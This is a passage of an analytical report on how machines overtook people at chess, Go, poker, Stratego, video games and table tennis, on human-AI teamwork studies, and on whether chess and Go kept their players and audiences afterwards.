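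Draws would have become more common even if people were still helping engines. The Spectator (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match were decisive, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. Those players had no engines at the board, and The Spectator attributes the change to better play. Correspondence results also compare teams with each other, so they can't show whether a team is better than its engine.

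To test whether a human partner still helps, organisers could enter an engine alone, with the same hardware and time. Edwards calls it "a fantasy" that anyone with Stockfish on a laptop could draw against correspondence players, and challenges those who believe it to prove it.

A small human contribution would be hard to detect in such a test. Suppose a team wins 2% of its games against the engine and draws the rest, for a score of 51%. The team would have to play about 200 games for that one-point lead to reach twice its standard error. A player in a 17-player final plays only 16 games, and the 33rd final took almost three years. Organisers of engine matches use openings that favour one side, and doing the same here would produce more wins and might give an answer sooner.

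### Judgement, hardware or clerical error?

Edwards won the 32nd final on a tiebreak, with two wins (against Bock and Miroslav Michalek) and 14 draws. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his wins resulted from a clerical error.

Edwards's best evidence that human judgement matters comes from older games. Besides the win against Lobanov, he describes a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas in which the engines of the time gave the highest rating to a line that kept an extra pawn. That line led to a drawn endgame because the defender could block the position. Edwards chose a different rook move and reached an endgame he could win. The engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart.

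These games show that a person could still find moves that engines missed, at least in 2017. But Edwards picked them as examples of his own success, so they don't show how often human ideas helped or wasted time. He also says engines with neural networks have since changed everything. In 2023 he thought the main hope left for people might be to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvres in positions with fixed pawns.

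Edwards tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to force one of Black's pawns forward until he could attack with his rooks. After 37 moves of manoeuvring, the pawn had advanced as far as he wanted for the time being. Edwards believed he could force it to advance again, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. So he tried something else, and the game was drawn anyway.

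Hardware also seems to matter less than it did. Edwards has two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but he denies that better machines won him the title. He does think Russian players finished near the bottom of a recent correspondence team event mainly because sanctions left them without powerful computers. Results in the championship finals don't fit that explanation well. Osipov, a Russian, scored as many points as Edwards, and three of the ten players who shared the next title were also Russian.

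Uski (2023) wrote in a forum thread about that final, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, that another of the ten, Tansel Turgut, was using a machine with two large server processors. If so, the machine didn't help him score more than the other nine. That is what one would expect if all the players had enough computing power to avoid losing.

Another participant in the thread, Uri Blass, predicted that the final might have only one win, caused by somebody miscopying an engine's move. There was more than one win, but of the 27 decisive games in the 32nd and 33rd finals, 23 were losses by Bock or Dronov, and Edwards's clerical error may account for one of the other four. An engine connected directly to the server wouldn't miscopy a move. In top correspondence chess, human partners now affect results more clearly through accidents than through good ideas.

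### Human and AI teams outside games

Researchers have compared people, AI systems and teams of the two on many other tasks, such as classifying images and detecting fake reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team.

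On average, human-machine teams did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. But the teams did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23 and a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

| Comparison with the better partner | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
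| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The team's performance depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. The team would score four points below the AI if, for example, the person overruled it on 20 reviews out of 100 and was right about only eight of them. When the researchers who ran that study asked people to classify pictures of birds, the people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

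Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain both results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave each partner separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was positive, but the confidence interval was far too wide to conclude that dividing the work helps.

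The averages also hide large differences between experiments. The review compares the team with whichever partner scores higher alone. When the person and the AI are about equally good, chance partly determines which one scores higher, so this standard is slightly too hard for the team to meet. The review also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone, where a team could be most useful.

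Most of the participants had little chance to learn how to work with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment was a single session of 30 trials with no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Teams in those conditions had an average g of 0.12 relative to the better partner alone, compared with −0.17 for the rest. The interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.69, so feedback may have had no effect.

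The difference between results with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The average effect size (g) was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, though its interval included zero, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. However, no experiment in the review compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

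Freestyle chess in 2008 was an exception to the general pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Engines were already stronger than people, but teams of people and engines were generally better than engines alone. Freestyle players could practise for years and learned the result of every game. They could also check an idea with an engine before playing it, whereas people in most of the experiments saw the AI's output and then had to decide for themselves.

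## Why did some games hold out longer than chess?

Chess engines overtook the best people by about 2006. Go programs took another ten years, and no program beat the world's leading Stratego player in a match until 2025. A game can hold out because it needs more computing power than chess, because nobody knows how to write a good program for it, or because playing it requires a body. Computing power alone therefore doesn't determine the order in which machines overtake people.

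### Judging a Go position

Go has far more moves to search than chess. Thompson and colleagues point out that after one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. A Go board has 361 points, so at the start of a game, looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by about 19, even with ideal pruning. A machine nearly 7,000 times as fast could therefore look only three turns further ahead.

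In Go, evaluating the position at the end of each line of play was a bigger obstacle. A chess program can get a useful estimate of who is ahead by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and a group that looks safe may be captured after a fight fifty moves later. Searching further ahead does little good if the program can't accurately evaluate the positions it reaches.

In 2006 programmers found a way around this, called Monte Carlo tree search. Instead of scoring a position with a formula, the program finishes the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often it wins. It spends most of these trial games on the moves that have done best, but keeps testing the others in case their early results were unlucky. A common version next tries the move with the highest value of

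w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of trial games that began with the move, w is how many of them the program won, N is the total number of trial games, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move that won 36 of 60 trials scores 0.60 + 0.28, or 0.88. A move that won 5 of 10 scores 0.50 + 0.68, or 1.18, so the program tries it next despite its lower share of wins.

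A program using this method reached the rank of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board. On the full board, no program beat a professional without a handicap until AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015.

AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. This network let the search skip most legal moves. The value network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position, so the program no longer relied on random endings alone.

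Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. They count each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips as 16 processors, which makes about 36,000, or 75 times Deep Blue's 480, and they treat modern chips as 100 times better. The count of 16 is little more than a guess. They note that each of AlphaGo's 48 specialised AI chips has about 65,000 units for multiplying numbers, so the true ratio could be much higher.

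The estimate is weaker support for the hardware explanation than it seems, because it measures the computing power DeepMind used, not what Go required. An increase of 7,500 times is about 13 doublings in the 19 years between the two matches, or one about every 18 months, which is close to the usual pace of hardware progress. But within two years, better training had made most of that hardware unnecessary. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which ran on four AI chips instead of 48, won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

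### Why hidden cards defeat ordinary search

A chess engine can evaluate a position without knowing how the players got there, but a poker program can't. Suppose the pot holds $100, and the last player to act can bet another $100. If this player bets only with winning hands, the opponent should always fold, and the bet never earns anything extra. If a third of the bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, which breaks even. The value of betting with a strong hand therefore depends on how often the same player would have bet with a weak one, which a program will miss if it searches ahead only from the cards it holds.

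The program must also vary its play at random. If it always made the same move with the same cards, an opponent could work out the cards from the move.

Libratus, which beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017, worked out a strategy for all the possible hands together. This is feasible in poker because a player can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards, and the two players' pairs make about 1.6 million combinations. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, explain why the approach fails in larger games such as Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. A program can't ignore the positions it has ruled out, because its opponent may not know that it has ruled them out. It must also consider what the opponent thinks the program has ruled out,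 and so on. This chain can include 10^18 positions, far too many to list.

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, cuts the chain short. It ignores any position that the opponent can tell it has ruled out. It also randomly samples at most a few hundred of the positions that remain possible and works out a strategy for those. This could in theory discard something important, but it works well in practice. In 2024 Obscuro, running on ordinary consumer hardware, beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to four in fast games.

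Obscuro used Stockfish to evaluate positions, so it already had superhuman judgement of ordinary chess. The missing part had been a way to search with hidden pieces. Zhang and Sandholm's tests suggest that faster hardware would have been a poor substitute. Increasing Obscuro's time per move from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds, which gave it 256 times as much computing, added about 240 Elo points. Its 85% score against the best earlier program corresponds to a lead of about 300. The older program might have gained more from extra time than Obscuro did, but it would have needed a great deal more time to catch up.

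### Stratego

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher-ranked one usually survives. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe how they built Ataraxos, the program that beat Pim Niemeijer. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learned from self-play. In games with hidden information, self-play can go around in circles. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a program learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the networks for becoming too predictable. They started with a strong penalty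 and allowed large changes in play, then reduced both as training went on.

A third network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The computer records every piece in self-play games, so the researchers could train this network to predict the true arrangement from what a player would have seen. It predicts one piece at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. For example, if it has identified one piece as the enemy's only marshal, it won't identify another as the marshal.

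Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of likely arrangements from this network. It tries each candidate move in those arrangements, plays on for up to 40 turns with its own network choosing for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts its choice by a limited amount towards the moves that did best. Sokota and colleagues measured what each part contributed.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
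|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search, with guesses that assume a random opponent | 2148 |
| Search, with the trained guessing network | 2218 |
| Same search, with no limit on departures from the trained play | 1733 |

The trained guesses seem to add about 70 points, though the margins of error are about 40 points either way. Without the limit, search made the program much worse because it learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. Most of the program's strength came from training. In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, a version without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

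The match with Niemeijer was a fairly demanding test of Ataraxos. He had three weeks to play the 20 games and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos scored 85%, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Such a lead is harder to achieve in Stratego than in chess, because luck and bluffing narrow the margins. But researchers found the flaw in KataGo by training a program to look for weaknesses, which is a much stronger test than one person looking for them over 20 games.

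DeepMind made a serious attempt at Stratego in 2022. Its program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website, but most of the best players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, but most of the top-ranked players who faced it beat it.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
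| Positions used in training | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The cost estimate for DeepNash is rough because it relies on one researcher's memory of how long the training took. Newer chips and a very fast simulator account for some of Ataraxos's saving, but they can't explain why it needed 34 times fewer games, since faster hardware doesn't reduce the number of games a program needs to learn from. The $8,000 figure leaves out the researchers' time and any failed experiments. Even so, DeepNash fell short using hundreds of times as much computing as Ataraxos needed to succeed, so a shortage of hardware can't have kept people ahead.

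### Speed and restricted rules in video games

StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide information too, and players act continuously instead of taking turns. Programs for both games learned from enormous numbers of matches and played without search. When they won, people disputed whether they had competed with humans on equal terms.

In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. It made fewer actions per minute than they did on average, but in battles it had short bursts of precise commands that no person could match. It could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. MaNa then beat a version that had to use the camera, though DeepMind had trained that version for only a week. In 2019 a new version, with a camera and stricter limits on its speed, ranked above 99.8% of active players in Europe.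 That ranking doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best person under those limits.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota world champions, by two games to none in April 2019. The teams could choose from only 17 of Dota's more than 100 characters, and the program received the state of the game as data instead of reading it from a screen. OpenAI built in a delay of about a fifth of a second, similar to a person's reaction time. The program then won more than 99% of some 7,000 games against the public, so its win over OG wasn't luck, but that win applies only to the restricted game.

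A more recent program plays Generals.io, a simpler strategy game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid report that it reached first place among more than 5,000 players using a modest amount of computation. They left out several techniques that earlier projects had relied on, such as first imitating human players, and found that simpler training was enough.

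### Robots in sport

In sport, a machine has to see the ball and reach it in time, as well as choose a good shot. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, is a robot arm on a moving base. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against players with more than ten years' experience, according to heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, but it could not yet beat professionals.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of best-of-three matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

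| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Ace won at least three-quarters of its matches against each of the women, but half or fewer against three of the four men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, similarly thought that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only about 50th among men. She expected men with more power or better serves to break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements also show that the professionals put much more spin on the ball than Ace can.

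All eight players were new to Ace and might do better with practice. Hirano said that she normally reads an opponent's state of mind and couldn't do that with a robot. People who prepared for chess programs held them off for several years, and nobody has had the chance to prepare for Ace in that way. According to heise, Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, compared the robot to Deep Blue, but the comparison is premature because Deep Blue beat the world champion and Ace hasn't played the best men.

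Ace's matches followed official competition rules, but those rules don't make the players' senses or bodies equal. Ace follows the ball with nine high-speed cameras and three units that help to measure spin, according to Particle.news' *Sony AI’s Ace Robot Defeats Elite Table Tennis Players in Regulated Matches*. A human player watches with two eyes from one end of the table.

Humanoid robots are much further behind. In August 2026 one exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing. Beijing News' *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) quotes the leader of a competing team, who said Ding was feeding it balls to keep the rally going, although some forced it to take large steps sideways. The robot had no cameras of its own and relied on ten around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). By November, two robots at a trade fair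 in Shanghai could keep a rally going for 142 shots, Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) reports. Long rallies require good control, but in a match each player tries to end the rally.

At the same event in Beijing, a humanoid robot played tennis against Zheng Jie, a former champion. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that the robot returned forehands and backhands until a high ball pushed it off balance, and that it fell on its back and got up again.

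Drone racing is a more equal contest because the person and the program can fly the same kind of drone. In results published in 2023, the University of Zurich's program Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. It used only the drone's own camera and sensors, but it reacted several times faster than the pilots, and the races took place on a single indoor track. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

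### What a forecast needs besides a hardware trend

The order in which the board and card games fell doesn't match the hardware that the winning programs used.

| Game | First match win over a top player | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | 480 specialised processors |
| Go | 2016 | about 2,250 chips |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 2017 | a large computing cluster |
| Fog of War chess | 2024 | an ordinary consumer computer |
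| Stratego | 2025 | one AI chip |

The table shows that winning the last two games didn't require bigger machines than the ones that had already won at Go. It doesn't show that Stratego needs less computing than chess, because a chip from 2025 is far more powerful than one from 1997. The order in which machines won these games also depends on which games researchers chose to work on. Large teams worked on chess and Go for decades, but few worked on Fog of War chess.

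A hardware trend is most useful once someone has a method that keeps improving with more computing power. Chess had one by the 1970s, and a trend line drawn in 1989 came within a few years of Deep Blue's victory. Stratego had no such method in 2022. Suppose a forecaster that year had guessed that DeepNash would need ten times as much computing power to beat the best players. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget would have been enough in about 2029. Hardware trends could not have predicted that a different method would win four years earlier at a tiny fraction of the cost.

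A forecast also has to consider how the machine will practise. Ataraxos played about 270 games a second for a week. If a game of table tennis takes five minutes, a robot would need more than 1,500 years to play as many. Ace therefore learns mostly in simulation, where faster computers help. But some serves that worked in simulation failed on the real table, and Sony AI needed matches against increasingly strong players to learn what their shots were like. The robot also needed stronger motors, a base more than 4 kilograms lighter and faster ball detection. Detection time fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5, and a ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 3 centimetres in the time saved.

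Finally, the forecast has to specify the terms of the contest. Hirano estimates that a robot arm with a dozen cameras and sensors can already beat nearly all the women in the world at table tennis. It may need only a better serve and more spin to beat the top men. Engineers would have to solve several more problems before a humanoid that sees with its own cameras could do the same, and knowing when one type of robot will succeed is little help in predicting when the other will.

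## Do people stop playing and watching once machines are better?

Chess is the longest test of whether people abandon a game once machines outplay them. Engines overtook the best players about twenty years ago, so any loss of interest has had time to appear.

### Chess players before and after Deep Blue

US Chess, the national federation, has one of the few membership counts that start well before 1997. Most of its members play in rated tournaments, so the count leaves out people who only play at home or online. In the table, the figures for round years up to 2012 come from a list in the forum thread *USCF members by year*, those for 2003 and 2005 from US Chess, and the rest from its *Promotional Memberships Report* (2025).

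| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 52,898 |
| 1995 | 81,808 |
| 2000 | 85,396 |
| January 2003 | 94,937 |
| October 2005 | 80,519 |
| 2012 | 77,254 |
| February 2020 | 94,948 |
| April 2021 | 51,777 |
| February 2024 | 117,716 |
| June 2025 | 111,898 |

Membership grew by 55% in the five years to 1995 and kept growing, more slowly, after Deep Blue's victory. Macauley Peterson, a reader of the blog Chess for All Ages (2014), attributed the growth in the 1990s to a boom in school chess.

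US Chess raised its dues in January 2003 and had lost 15% of its members by October 2005. Engines were overtaking the best players in those years, so they may have contributed to the fall, but membership then held steady for three years while engines moved further ahead. Membership had also fallen before any program could challenge a world champion. It rose from 11,202 in 1968 to 59,779 in 1974, a period when Bobby Fischer's pursuit of the world title was in the news, then fell to 52,898 by 1990.

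The pandemic cut membership by 45%, far more than any change that engines could have caused. Membership then reached a record in February 2024, 44% above the 1995 figure, while the US population grew by less than a third. Cheap memberships for schools, which US Chess sells in blocks of vouchers, probably explain part of that record. US Chess issued 19,643 vouchers in the year to May 2024, up from 4,432 the year before. The increase of about 15,200 is close to the 17,500 members it gained after February 2023, when membership passed 100,000 for the first time (US Chess, 2023).

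Online play has grown much faster. Chess.com had one million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014 and 100 million in 2022, according to its *Chess Stats* (2025), and 252 million by the end of March 2026, according to its *The Board Report* (2026). These totals include people who signed up once and never came back. In early 2026, an average of 9.7 million people used the site each day, which was about 4% of the membership and 17.7% more than a year earlier.

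Members can also play against bots on the website at any time, yet *State of Chess* (2026) counts just over 23 million games between two people on 17 February 2026. Many people evidently still prefer a human opponent.

This growth contradicts the prediction that people would stop playing, but it doesn't show that strong engines are good for chess. The internet made it easier to find an opponent, and *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) links a surge in India to Gukesh Dommaraju, who in 2024 became the youngest world champion in history. Chess might have grown even more without engines.

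### Prize money and audiences

Gukesh is defending his title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan in the 2026 world chess championship, which began in Geneva in November. Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) describes them as two of the world's youngest grandmasters, and both were 20 when the match began. The prize fund is $2.5 million, including $200,000 for each game won, according to UZA's *Sindorov* (2026).

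The world championship prize fund was also $2.5 million in 2024 (FIDE, 2024). Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, worth more than $7 million today. The prize fund has therefore fallen well below its 1990 level, but two or three matches are too few to establish a trend, and sponsors' budgets depend on much more than the strength of engines.

Other income has grown. Chess.com takes in more than $100 million a year and offered $2 million in prizes on its 2023 tour, according to Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year*. In 2025 Carlsen won $250,000 at the Esports World Cup, an event mainly for video games. In 2026 the investment firm CVC announced that one of its funds would invest in Chess.com. These sums don't show how much a typical professional earns, because only a few of the 1,306 grandmasters active in August 2025 compete for the largest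 prizes.

Chess audiences before and after 1997 are hard to compare because nobody was streaming chess then. The 2021 title match peaked at 613,000 simultaneous viewers, a record for chess streaming, and people watched 12.6 million hours in total, according to Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021). Carlsen didn't play in the 2023 match, but people still watched more than 11 million hours, according to Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren to draw interest in the millions* (2024). Chessdom also repeats a claim that 100 to 200 million people a day followed the 2013 match on television in India and Norway, but that range is too wide and its origin too unclear to be much use as a baseline.

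People can also watch tournaments between engines. In August 2018, according to The New Atlantis, Chess.com began streaming a contest between two dozen engines that ran day and night for a month. Pete Cilento, an editor at Chess.com, said that Leela Chess Zero had gained many fans because it "plays superhuman chess in a human way". Audience figures are much scarcer for engine events than for human ones, but *Chess Stats* names four of Chess.com's most-watched broadcasts, and people played in all of them.

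| Platform | Broadcast | Views |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Tiebreaks of the 2023 world championship | 2.13 million |
| YouTube | Levy Rozman against Eric Rosen, 2021 | 2.09 million |
| Twitch | Second day of PogChamps 3 | 1.9 million |
| Twitch | Sixth game of the 2021 world championship | 1.8 million |

### Why weaker players draw a crowd

PogChamps is a tournament for internet personalities and other celebrities, most of them beginners. Rozman and Rosen are International Masters, one title below grandmaster, and Rozman is also a popular streamer. A viewer who wanted the best possible moves would watch engines, or the world championship for the best human moves, rather than PogChamps.

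In 2024 the streamer IShowSpeed played the boxer Manny Pacquiao at chess, with more than 250,000 people watching on a single channel. Dexerto's *Hikaru & GothamChess stunned as IShowSpeed vs Pacquiao breaks chess stream record* (2024) compares this with the Candidates, the tournament that decides who challenges the world champion. Its audience peaked at 337,656 across many channels, but at only 141,708 on the largest. Nationality also matters. On the first day of Gukesh's 2024 title match, one Indian stream had more viewers than Chess.com's coverage in all languages combined, according to Chessdom's *World Chess Championship 2024 day 1* (2024).

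These audiences fit Susskind's view that spectators care about who is playing and how, as well as the quality of the result. Runners still race although cars are faster because a race compares people with one another. Similarly, an engine's chess rating doesn't affect whether Gukesh is better than Sindarov.

Engines may even help spectators. Most fans can't tell who is winning a game between grandmasters, but an engine can turn the position into a score that anyone can read. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer who built a popular website for following Carlsen's games, told The New Atlantis that televised chess in Norway depended on both Carlsen and computer analysis. He provides such analysis himself, and a fair test of his opinion would compare audiences with and without it. Still, broadcasters seem to agree. The official coverage in Geneva includes estimated winning chances and an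 AI tool that predicts the next move, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026).

### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a harder case because Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players, retired in 2019, more than three years after losing to AlphaGo. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* reports that he had seen Go as an art form tied to his own character, and that he came to believe AI was unbeatable and he would always be second-best. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (June 2020) quotes him as saying that AI had made him question whether the game was really that valuable. Four years later he said that he had no longer been able to enjoy Go, and that people had largely lost their awe for originality since AI appeared (Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2024)).

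This is good evidence of why Lee retired, but it doesn't show that the public lost interest. He was also about 36 when he retired, and younger professionals have gained more from studying with engines. Other professionals of his generation and the next, including Shin Jin-seo, kept playing.

Lee thinks the AlphaGo match attracted people to Go, and wrote in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that the game became even more popular in Korea afterwards. Kim reports that Lee said in March 2026 that AI teaching could make Go easier to take up. Both statements need some caution, because he made the first on the blog of Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer, and the second while demonstrating a start-up's AI product.

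Korean Go has trouble attracting younger players. When the government announced a plan to promote the game in December 2021, people in their 20s and 30s made up only 9% of players, according to Asia Business Daily's *Go Rank and Grade System Standardized... Skill Measurement Using AI*. They were about a quarter of the population. But these people were between about 14 and 34 when AlphaGo beat Lee. If most players learn Go as children, most of this age group had passed it over before AI was any good at it. Computer games and other entertainment are a more likely reason, although the 9% figure doesn't show what those people did instead.

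Go's prestige may also have started to slip before AlphaGo. Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo Interested After Watching Big Go Game* reports that enthusiasts associate the golden age of Korean Go with five players, including Lee Chang-ho, who turned professional in 1986. More recently, Korean players have won major international tournaments without much public attention. In 2024 Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo's Go, the Lingering Echo Amidst Swirling Pollen* complained of indifference from the government and society, and of a controversy over a Go budget of "zero won". A championship may mean less to the public now that a home computer could win it. However, home computers have been able to beat chess champions for longer, and technology companies now pay to put their names on the chess title match, as Google did in 2024 and Salesforce in 2026.

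A better test would follow the number of players, professionals and sponsors in several countries from well before 2016. Japan would be a useful comparison because Choi and colleagues thought its professionals were less interested in engines. If AI drives people away from Go, the game should have declined less in Japan than in Korea and China, after allowing for how quickly each country's players were ageing.

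### Memorised openings and uniform play

Some critics accept that people still play but argue that engines have made the games worse to play and watch. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, top grandmasters may prepare the first fifteen moves or more at home, and engines have shown that many openings once thought playable are bad. The essay's main example of the effect on play is the 2018 world championship match, in which Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve regular games.

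Long-term figures don't support blaming engines for draws. The New Atlantis cites an analysis by the data scientist Randy Olsen, who found that draws had become up to three times as common since 1850 but slightly less common since about 1990, so most of the rise came before players had strong engines. The twelve straight draws in the 2018 match were also unusual. Even if each game had an 80% chance of ending in a draw, such a run would happen only about 7% of the time. Three years later Carlsen beat Ian Nepomniachtchi by 7½ to 3½ in eleven games, a score that requires at least four decisive games.

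The complaint about uniform play has better support, at least from Riedl and Bogert's results on Lichess. The evidence is less clear for Go professionals. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that they now copy the moves AI suggests instead of developing their own style, and that Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. But this means he plays a different move in more than half of all positions. A very strong player would match a very strong engine fairly often even without studying it, so the figure would need to be compared with the match rate of top players before 2016.

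Players disagree about whether engines have made chess less creative, and most of the evidence is personal. Judit Polgár told The New Atlantis that she struggled to adapt to engines because they often showed her that her creative ideas weren't good. In *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*, the grandmaster Markoš (2026) writes that chess players now hardly look for answers themselves. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand was more relaxed. *Weekend Diversion* (esiegel, 2013) quotes him comparing the question to asking an astronomer whether he minds that "a telescope does all the work".

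### Cheating

The comparison with running doesn't hold for cheating. A runner can't secretly use a car in a stadium race, but a chess player at home can check every move with an engine on a phone. Players have also used engines illegally in professional Go.

In June 2026 Chess.com received about 1.04 million reports of suspected cheating and closed 148,623 accounts, 18 of which belonged to players with chess titles, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). It had closed about 125,000 in September 2025 and 105,000 that October (*Fair Play Update*, 2025). Most of the accounts it closes are new, according to GamesBeat's *Chess.com closes 100k accounts monthly for fair play violations*. People open about 5 million accounts a month, so the June closures equaled about 3% of new accounts.

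These figures measure the cheating that the site detects, which may be much less than the total. They can also rise because detection improves, and in October 2025 Chess.com introduced new rules for banning cheats automatically. So the figures don't show whether a typical game is more or less likely to involve an engine than it was a few years ago.

They also don't show how many honest players leave because they no longer trust their opponents. Some probably do, but not enough to stop the number of daily users from growing. The damage may be greater in professional chess, where an unproven accusation can follow a player for years. Carlsen's 2022 dispute with the grandmaster Hans Niemann over alleged cheating, the best-known scandal of the engine era, also gave people another reason to pay attention to chess and became the subject of a Netflix documentary.

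## Does the pattern extend to work outside games?

Chess stayed popular after machines mastered it because players and spectators care about who makes the moves. Someone who hires an accountant or a programmer usually cares more about the result. If machines surpass these workers as they surpassed grandmasters, the workers could therefore lose far more than the grandmasters did.

### What made games favourable to machines

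Games have fixed rules, so a computer can simulate them exactly. They also have a clear score, so a program's performance can be measured without asking a person. Programs can practise quickly, which is how Ataraxos could play 163 million games of Stratego in a week. Most of these games have two sides, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so a program can practise against itself. At work, an employee may have to satisfy a manager, several colleagues and a customer who all want different things and haven't explained them clearly.

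Other kinds of work share these features to very different degrees.

| Work | Fixed rules | Clear score | Cheap practice | One opponent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | For proofs, but not for choosing problems | Yes | No opponent |
| Programming | Mostly | Where good tests exist | Yes | No opponent, but many users |
| Research | Few | Often only after months or years | Rarely | No, it involves colleagues and rivals |
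| Personal services | Few | Rarely | No | No, and every client is different |

Mathematics comes closest to a game because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, though this doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Code either passes a test or fails it, but the tests may not cover something users need. A researcher may wait years to learn whether a new direction was a good one. Therapists and childminders have no accurate simulator to practise in, and a client can be satisfied with therapy without getting any better.

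The table suggests where machines will succeed first, but they may still succeed later at work that lacks one of the listed features. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which gives them a record of how people do many kinds of work. They therefore need less practice of their own than AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess.

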